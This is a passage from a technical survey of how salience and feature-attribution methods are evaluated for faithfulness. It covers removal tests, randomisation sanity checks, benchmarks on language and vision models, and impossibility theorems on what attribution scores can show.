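The main objection to removal tests is that they use inputs unlike the training data, so the output may fall because the input is damaged rather than because evidence is missing. In the example above, random removal's score of 0.45 is probably mostly due to this damage, although some random pairs will include real evidence.

Hooker and colleagues responded in 2019 with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

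1. Compute a salience map for every training image.
2. Replace the highest-scored pixels in each image.
3. Train a new model with the same structure and starting weights on the altered images.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of the original model.

The new model was trained on altered images, so a large fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held useful information. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) note in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that several methods did little better on ROAR than a random ranking.

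But ROAR tests a different model from the one the maps explain. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its beak, and a faithful map marks the beak. The retrained network can learn to use the tail instead, and its accuracy will hardly fall, so the faithful map scores badly. An unfaithful map can also score well. Phang and colleagues found that both kinds of learned mask they tested passed ROAR, including the kind trained against a pool of classifiers, which may not explain any particular one. ROAR is unlikely to detect that fault, because a map scores well if it marks whatever is useful to a new classifier.

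The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer, since a dog-shaped grey hole still suggests a dog. Tomsett and colleagues point out that ROAR requires a lot of computation and can assess only a method as a whole, not an individual map.

Another response is to train the original model on inputs with missing parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, includes a condition called validity in its definition of faithfulness, which says that the model's training must have included the interventions.

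Guide Labs' model Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens. For each training text, the software picks a probability between 0 and 1 and masks each token with that probability, so some texts have only a few gaps and others are almost entirely masked. An input token's score is the output token's logit with the original text minus its logit with the input token masked. Madsen and colleagues had earlier masked tokens in the same way during fine-tuning, and Guide Labs extends this to all of pretraining.

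The model has then seen masked tokens in training, but a model trained to fill gaps also infers what belongs in them. In "a dull, [gap] film", it will predict another negative word, so masking "tedious" may barely change the output even if the model used the word when it was present. The score therefore measures what the token adds to its context, much like Shapley values computed by inferring a missing feature from the others.

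Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Training with masking therefore seems practical, on the developer's own figures, but it doesn't help with a model already trained without it. A method called F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy of such a model on damaged inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that the results then apply to the fine-tuned copy rather than the model people use.

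### Two ways to remove a word

Basu and Chakraborty leave the model unchanged and vary how tokens are removed. In their main experiments, they test sufficiency by keeping the 20% of tokens that a map scores highest and removing the rest. They either delete the other tokens or use "retrieval infill", which replaces them with tokens from other texts, excluding any that would hint at the label. They then repeat the test with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of these selections that the map beats, so 50% is chance.

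In their example, a model scores a short review 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text 0.50. The map marks "gorgeous" and "seductive". These two words alone score 0.72, so they preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the evidence, and the win rate is 92%. When unrelated words fill the gaps, the score drops to 0.61, which preserves 39% of the evidence, and the win rate drops to 68%.

They tested attention maps and gradient maps on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and on four English tasks. Some of the win rates were:

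| Model, task and map | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

On sentence pairs, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, attention is slightly better than the gradient for Llama 3.2 in the deletion test and far worse in the infill test. Running only one of the tests would have hidden this disagreement.

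Such large gaps were unusual. On short texts the median gap for attention maps was 1.7 percentage points, and changing the method moved 5 of 28 results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and treating any gap as uncertainty about the map. Infill is also imperfect, because the inserted words may carry evidence about the label or confuse the model.

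Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English win rates were below 50%, and 14 of those were for gradient maps. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations worse than random. That is too strong for some of them, such as one at 49.6%, but nine were below 45%. In the bad cases, the gradient often gave its highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. This resembles the first-token preference that Kamp and colleagues found in models trained with random labels.

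The random comparison also changes the conclusions drawn from older measures. In a separate experiment, Basu and Chakraborty scored whole reasoning steps instead of words, across 120 combinations of model, reasoning task and measure. Raw ERASER scores and win rates led to different conclusions in 53 combinations, and in 49 of these only the raw score was favourable. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a set of common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%. As in the example with two random tokens, removing almost anything ruined the answer.

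Results varied by language too. Attention maps in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic had win rates between 12.0% and 82.7%. It would be easy to conclude that the maps work better in some languages than others, but each language had its own dataset. To separate the two effects, Basu and Chakraborty translated English film reviews into French and German:

| GPT-2, attention maps | French | German |
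|---|---|---|
| Texts written in the language | 15.8% | 52.4% |
| Translated English reviews | 37.6% | 34.1% |

German was far ahead on the native texts and slightly behind on the translated ones, so the figures don't support a ranking of languages. They may not be very stable either, since a table in the appendix gives 49.0% for what appears to be the same French test listed here at 15.8%.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared the maps with words that people had marked as the reason for the label. On three models tested with sentence pairs, overlap with the marked words had almost no correlation with the win rate in the removal test (absolute value below 0.04).

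### Thirteen methods on eight image models

Most tests of image salience used convolutional networks. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues checked whether the results hold for vision transformers. Their benchmark covers 13 methods and eight models, with the same 1,000 photographs for each. The models were one convolutional network (ResNet-50), the plain transformer ViT-B/16 and six newer designs.

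One of their measures, faithfulness correlation, changes 224 features at a time and correlates the total score of those features with the change in output. It did not distinguish between the methods. The averages all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test for consistent differences in rank across the models gave p = 0.57, above the 0.05 threshold usually used as evidence of a difference.

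This result reflects the measure more than the maps. Each correlation came from only 20 changes, each affecting less than half a per cent of the image. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 1/√19 = 0.23. The benchmark's scores for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, about what chance would produce. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 changes instead of the software's default of 100 to save time, and they limit their conclusion to this setting.

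A second removal measure, which takes out features in order of their scores, separated the methods a little better, but its results changed sign between models. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S, a transformer that mixes local and global attention.

The clearest differences were in localisation. The pointing game counts how often a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random pixel falls inside one 61% of the time. A stricter measure is the share of the map's total score that falls within the object's exact outline, which would be 0.18 for a random map.

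| Measure and method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Pointing game, VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Share in outline, Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Share in outline, VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM had a perfect score on Swin-B, but only about half of its total salience fell on the object. No method exceeded 0.60 on this stricter measure, and VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models.

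How the methods ranked on one model did not reliably predict how they ranked on another. When the methods were ranked by pointing game, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. Developers can therefore infer little about how well a method will do on a newer transformer from how well it does on a convolutional network. The models also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not be the only cause. These rankings concern location, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

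The benchmark also measured how much a map changes when the image changes very slightly, with lower scores meaning more stable maps. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher derivatives, scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. A few extreme images caused most of the ViT-B/16 score, since the median in a rerun was about 2. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat, and a map that never changed would get a perfect score.

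### Removing patches from breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests in September 2026 on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They removed patches in four ways. The first three filled the patch with black, white or the scan's own lowest intensity. The black and white values were outside the range of any test scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the patch, which removes it from the computation without replacing it.

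The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout adds class gradients to attention rollout, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
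| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method performs about the same as random removal. This is probably because black patches ruin the prediction wherever they are, since 0.355 is close to the one third expected from guessing among three classes. With attention masking, random removal does much less harm, and Grad-CAM is clearly better than HiResCAM. Someone who tested only with black patches could have concluded that none of the maps was faithful.

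Poolpol and colleagues also noticed that such comparisons are unfair. The test measures confidence in one class, and Grad-CAM explains one class, while attention rollout gives the same map for every class. They therefore averaged each class-specific method's maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than ordinary rollout's 0.413. This suggests that part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from explaining a specified class, although the averaged versions also treated negative gradients differently.

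In one malignant case, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, so a radiologist would have had little reason to prefer any of them. Over the whole test set, however, the methods' scores differed widely. The study used one model, with an accuracy of 57%, and 116 test samples, so the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere. The effect of black patches is a concern beyond this study, because filling with a fixed colour is common.

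### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, left the images alone and changed the model. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should look different once the network has forgotten it. They did this in three ways:

- **Cascading randomisation.** They replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output and continuing down to the input, and computed a new map at each stage.
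- **Single-layer randomisation.** They randomised one layer and kept the others as trained.
- **Random labels.** They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.

The researchers used Inception v3, trained on photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared each pair of maps by rank correlation (with and without the signs of the scores), structural similarity, and the correlation between their edge directions.

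The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was randomized.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised many layers, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers.

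The cause is the multiplication by the input. Take a picture with two black pixels of value 0 and four white ones of value 1. Suppose the trained network's gradients for the white pixels are 2, −2, 1 and −1, and the random network's are 1, −1, −2 and 2. Multiplying by the input gives:

| Network | Black | Black | White | White | White | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
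| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is 0 for the signed scores and 0.5 for their absolute values. All of that agreement comes from the black pixels, which score zero for any network. A viewer who sees only the absolute values will see the same white shape in both maps.

### The comparison with edge detection

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, using no model and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some salience maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that failed their tests. Someone who sees the edges of a bird in a salience map will readily take them as the reason for the label "bird", even though an edge detector draws the same lines without any label.

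Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network of one convolutional layer, which slides a 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are active. In an even area, such as a clear sky, all the pixels have the same pattern of active ReLUs and so the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient. Edges can therefore appear in the map even when the filter is random. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they prove it only for this one.

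### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a good method can fail the test because of the images used. In a picture of a handwritten digit, everything except the digit is blank, so a trained network should rely on the digit and a random network will also respond mostly to it. Correct maps for the two networks would then look alike. Photographs with a single object in the centre may have the same problem.

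They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to look somewhere a random one would not:

- Half of the digits lost their bottom half, and a network had to tell complete digits from cut ones.
- Some pictures of digits also contained a rectangle or a circle. One network had to name the digit and another the added shape, and each was right 99% of the time.
- Pairs of small photographs appeared side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two determined the label. The network's accuracy was about 77%.

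On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and the random network. In the pictures with shapes, it marked the digit for one network and the shape for the other. In the pairs of photographs, it marked only the espresso for the trained network, but its map for the random network covered both photographs.

So the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model was too broad. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may also be too weak to be useful, because both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass it on a suitable task. They show example maps without similarity scores, and they tested only these two methods.

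The original result still matters for ordinary photographs. Guided backpropagation produced a convincing image of a bird for a network with random weights, so a similar image from a trained network is no evidence that the network relied on the bird. Yang and Kim's results support the same conclusion, because the method outlined dogs pasted into images even when the dogs barely affected the network's output.

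### The choice of measure

The test's result also depends on how the researcher processes the maps before comparing them. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops the signs because sign conventions may differ between the trained and the randomised model. In the six-pixel example above, that step alone raised the correlation from 0 to 0.5.

Cosine similarity, which treats each map as a vector and compares directions, is misleading for smooth maps without negative scores. The maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) rank the pixels in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.99. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that after full randomisation, its model's built-in maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, while the overlap between the top 10% of patches had fallen to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The maps therefore fail the randomisation test when compared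 by cosine similarity but pass it when compared by patch overlap.

The test also needs a rule for scoring constant maps. LIME and Kernel SHAP correctly produce such a map when a randomised network's output no longer changes with the input, but its rank correlation with any other map is undefined. *Playing the network backward* counts the similarity as zero, so the method passes.

Another problem with cascading randomisation is that the early layers keep their trained weights until the last stages. They still respond to the same parts of the picture, so even a faithful method should show some similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary check, citing problems with top-down randomisation raised in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022).

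The same method can also get different results on different networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), one method failed on one of the detectors tested. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that, for four methods including the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, randomisation changed the maps of ViT-B/16 more than those of the larger ViT-L/16. For integrated gradients, it changed the maps of both models by about the same amount.

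### Reading a pass and a fail

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights. A method that used the weights as the seed for random noise would pass every version of the test and explain nothing. A method can also be designed to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a variant of gradient times input whose maps go almost blank when any layer is randomised. This removes the misleading outline of the bird, but it doesn't show that the scores are right for the trained network.

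A failure on a suitable task is more informative, because it rules out using the map to find out what training has changed. It should also lower confidence in the method's other good results. For example, in *FedXCrop* (2026), which studied a network that detects crop diseases, SmoothGrad pointed to the diseased area of the leaf more often than Grad-CAM. But when the researchers randomised the final classifier, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was 0.75 for SmoothGrad and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. When they also randomised the last block of features, SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81.

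*FedXCrop* concludes that much of SmoothGrad's map comes from the structure of the image, and advises caution about the method's success in finding the disease. The correlation did fall to between 0.20 and 0.32 once earlier layers were randomized, so the map depends on something the network learned. But it apparently depends very little on the layers that turn the learned features into a diagnosis. A user who wants to know why the network chose one disease over another needs a map that depends on those layers.

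## What can be proved about the limits of salience scores

Tests on particular models don't show how a salience method would do on others, but a few theorems cover whole classes of models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves the best known of these. For a group of methods including SHAP and integrated gradients, someone who sees only the scores may do no better than guessing when predicting how the model responds to a small change in the input.

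### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a model rates loan applications, and an applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her rating. A test takes the salience scores for her application and outputs "raise" or "lower", possibly with some randomness. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a test by its worst case. Let R be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models whose rating rises with income near her application, and F the lowest among all models whose rating falls.

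A perfect test has R = F = 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "raise" gives R = 1 and F = 0. Any guess that ignores the scores has a sum of exactly 1, and the theorem implies that a test that uses them can't do better:

R + F ≤ 1

The same limit applies to other pairs of claims about small changes, for example that the output depends on a feature or that it doesn't. The theorem has four conditions:

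- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear. If the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score is the same as if its function were the whole model.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It has to include models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and continue in straight lines elsewhere, which networks with ReLU layers can do.
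- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. The proof covers the version of SHAP that fills in missing features without using the values of the other features.

One feature, z, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, is enough to show the idea behind the proof. Completeness alone determines its score, which is the output at z = 1 minus the output at z = 0.

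| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Gradient at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(z) = z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g(z) = 1.5z up to 0.8, then 2 − z | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| h(z) = 2.25z − 1 up to 0.8, then z | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| k(z) = z up to 0.5, then 1 − z | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |

A small increase in z raises f and lowers g, but z has a score of 1 in both models. A test based only on the score must therefore give the answer "raise" equally often for both. If it does so 70% of the time, it is right 70% of the time for f and 30% of the time for g, which adds up to 100%. The example extends to more features by linearity, since adding the same functions of other features to f and g keeps their scores equal. The proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours near the input.

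The other rows show two more ways to misread a score. Near the input, h is identical to f but has twice the score, and k has a score of zero although its output changes with z.

The gradient differs between f and g, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always gives the correct answer to such questions if the change is small enough. In this respect, the theorem strengthens the distinction between contribution and sensitivity. A score of 1 correctly measures how much the output rose between 0 and 1, but the applicant asked about the slope at 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that confused the two by taking Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival.

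The theorem doesn't cover changes that take a feature all the way to its baseline. With one feature, a complete score equals the effect of that change, but with several, interactions can make the two differ. In the "not bad" example, "not" had a Shapley value of 0.25, but removing it lowered the probability by 0.7.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and the problem is what users can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem when they describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That description better fits *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which presents a proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete.

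### Averages and experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at how often a test fails on average, using models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, an input of 1, and a baseline that is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope at the input is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. For the baselines the paper considers, the rate is between 25% and 50%.

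This error rate is serious for such simple models. The scores are still informative, because a user who knew the formula could work out *a* from the score and then compute the slope. But the usual interpretation of a positive score, that more of this feature raises the output, fails here.

The experiments used ten small networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs, one feature at a time was varied by up to 10% of its range in each direction. The salience scores were then tested on how well they predicted whether the output was higher on average above or below the feature's actual value, and whether it varied unusually strongly.

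SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all cases. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, as expected if the question is about sensitivity. On the images, every method was close to chance.

The image results are harder to interpret. Each feature was a single pixel, which may have very little effect on the output, and the software computed SHAP by hiding blocks of pixels rather than single ones. So a map could fail this test and still mark the right region of a photograph.

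### Asking the model directly

Someone who can run the model doesn't have to infer its behaviour from a score. For the functions f and g in the table, running both at 1.1 answers the question.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give a general procedure for finding out whether small changes to a group of features can raise the output by at least ε. The user runs the model on n random inputs in which each feature is up to δ above its actual value, and answers "yes" if the output rises for any of them. This never reports an effect that isn't there. For p features, the paper gives the probability of finding a real effect as

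1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))^p)^n

where L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. In the paper's example, L is 1, the features change by up to 5% and the output by at least 1%, so the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4. The formula then gives these numbers of runs for a 90% chance of finding the effect:

| Features that vary together | Model runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | about 22,000 |
| 20 | about 210 million |

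The paper rounds the second figure to 20,000. These figures can be too low, because the formula assumes that the region where the output rises lies entirely within the range tested. If the output rises only in one corner of that range, the region can be 2^p times smaller, and ten features would take about 22 million runs. Users also rarely know L for a neural network.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in the worst case no other way of choosing the inputs avoids this. Asking a narrower question avoids the exponential growth. For example, the ten features in their example could be the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. Searching for any combination of small pixel changes that matters takes thousands of runs, but testing what happens when plain background replaces the watermark takes one run besides the original.

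### Robust scores and useful advice

An applicant whom a model has turned down may want to know what to change. In this context, recourse means a change within a person's reach that gives them the outcome they want. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider two properties that such a person might expect from salience scores:

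- **Recourse sensitivity:** whenever recourse exists, changing the features in the direction of the scores leads to it.
- **Robustness:** the scores change continuously with the input, so nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations.

They prove that no method can guarantee both properties. For any nontrivial goal that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model on which every method lacks at least one of them.

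The model f(x) = x² is enough to show the conflict. Suppose the user can move x by up to 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving right works from any x of at least −0.25, and moving left works from any x of at most 0.25. The score must therefore be negative below −0.25, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.25, where only moving right works. If the score is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. A zero score means leaving x unchanged, even though moving in either direction would work there. SmoothGrad's score is 2x, so this happens at x = 0.

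By contrast, explanations that give the nearest input with the desired outcome always provide recourse if any exists, but they can give opposite advice to two almost identical people.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero. LIME with hand-drawn regions gave every pixel the same large positive score, which doesn't help the user either, because brightening every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged. The user could have got the picture accepted by darkening the background.

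They suggest several ways around the conflict:

- The explanation can list all the directions that work. At x = 0, it would say "left or right".
- It can use more abstract features in which the model is linear. In terms of x², the advice for the model above is always "more".
- The developer can use a simpler model. If the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes, each person has a single nearest acceptable input, and it moves continuously as their own features change.

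If none of these is possible, they would prioritize recourse over robustness. They expect the two to conflict in most non-trivial models, including linear models with an added quadratic feature. But the conflict arises only around points where the right advice changes, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies at any input.

### Adding one function to every logit

Maps of a single logit have a problem that doesn't depend on completeness or the baseline. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that this number can be any function of the input.

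Suppose a two-class model has the logits 2a and 0, where a and b are its input features. A second model adds 10b to both:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | 2a | 2a + 10b |
| Logit of class 2 | 0 | 10b |
| Gradient of logit 1 for a and b | 2 and 0 | 2 and 10 |
| Difference between the logits | 2a | 2a |

The two models give the same probabilities for every input, and b never affects those probabilities. But a gradient map of the second model's first logit scores b five times as high as a. Integrated gradients and occlusion would also give b a nonzero score, because the logit depends on it.

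*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an alteration to the image classifier VGG19 that left its output probabilities unchanged. After the alteration, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture whatever the class, while heatmaps based on probabilities stayed the same.

Ordinary training doesn't add such a function on purpose, and logit gradients often do look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this may be because a classifier's logits can also serve as an implicit model of what typical images of each class look like, and this model resembles the real data. In experiments on small photographs, gradients became more structured and more explanatory when training improved the resemblance, and less so when training reduced it. If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a logit map may show what makes an image typical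 of its class, which is not necessarily what the classifier uses to distinguish that class from others. They therefore recommend that removal tests measure probabilities or accuracy instead of logits.

Explaining a probability, a log-probability or the difference between two logits avoids the problem, because the added function cancels. The gradient of log p_c can be written as

Σₖ pₖ × (gradient of S_c − gradient of Sₖ)

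which is an average of differences between logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for probabilities on these grounds. In its preliminary tests, log-probabilities gave much the same maps, as they should for a method such as Grad-CAM that uses the gradient at a single input.

However, probabilities saturate when the model is confident. In the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, switching from logits to probabilities made integrated gradients much less precise on one dataset. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found that path-based methods did better with logits, while methods of the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities. Contrastive maps use the difference between two logits, which removes the shared function without the saturation that softmax adds, but the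 user has to choose a second class.

### How often the worst case occurs

These theorems prove that misleading models exist, but not that training often produces them, so salience methods may still be reliable in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out helpful structure from the training data or the learning algorithm. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) proves similar results about images that researchers generate to show what a network responds to, and discusses the same limitation. Its counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but it leaves open how likely they are after realistic training.

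The defence is strongest for models with low curvature. With one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, a complete score differs from the slope at the input by at most M/2, where M is the largest curvature between those two points. If the score is 1 and M is 1, the slope lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so increasing the feature slightly must raise the output. A smooth model that behaved like g, with a score of 1 and a slope of −1, would need M to be at least 4.

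Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove a version for many features in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. If a method is complete and linear, gives unused features a score of zero, and responds only moderately to small changes in the model, its scores stay close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline. The allowed error is proportional to M and to the number of features, so for a photograph it can be too large for the result to guarantee anything.

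Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative under extra assumptions, for example that the function has small gradients and low curvature, or that the tree is shallow. A gradient can also be informative if the developer guarantees that it holds throughout a region around the input.

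This standard is stricter than many users need. The gradient at one point gives little information about a complex model as a whole, but it correctly gives the effect of a tiny change at that point. Günther and colleagues have auditing and regulation in mind, where the person who receives an explanation may not be able to check it.

How much the worst case matters depends on who produced the model. A developer debugging her own network can reasonably care more about how often a method fails on networks like hers, which planted-cue tests can measure. An auditor can't assume that the model is typical, because a company could alter it, as in the VGG19 example, to make the maps misleading without changing any prediction. The auditor could defeat that particular alteration by asking for maps of probabilities, and could test what else the maps indicate if allowed to run the model on edited inputs.
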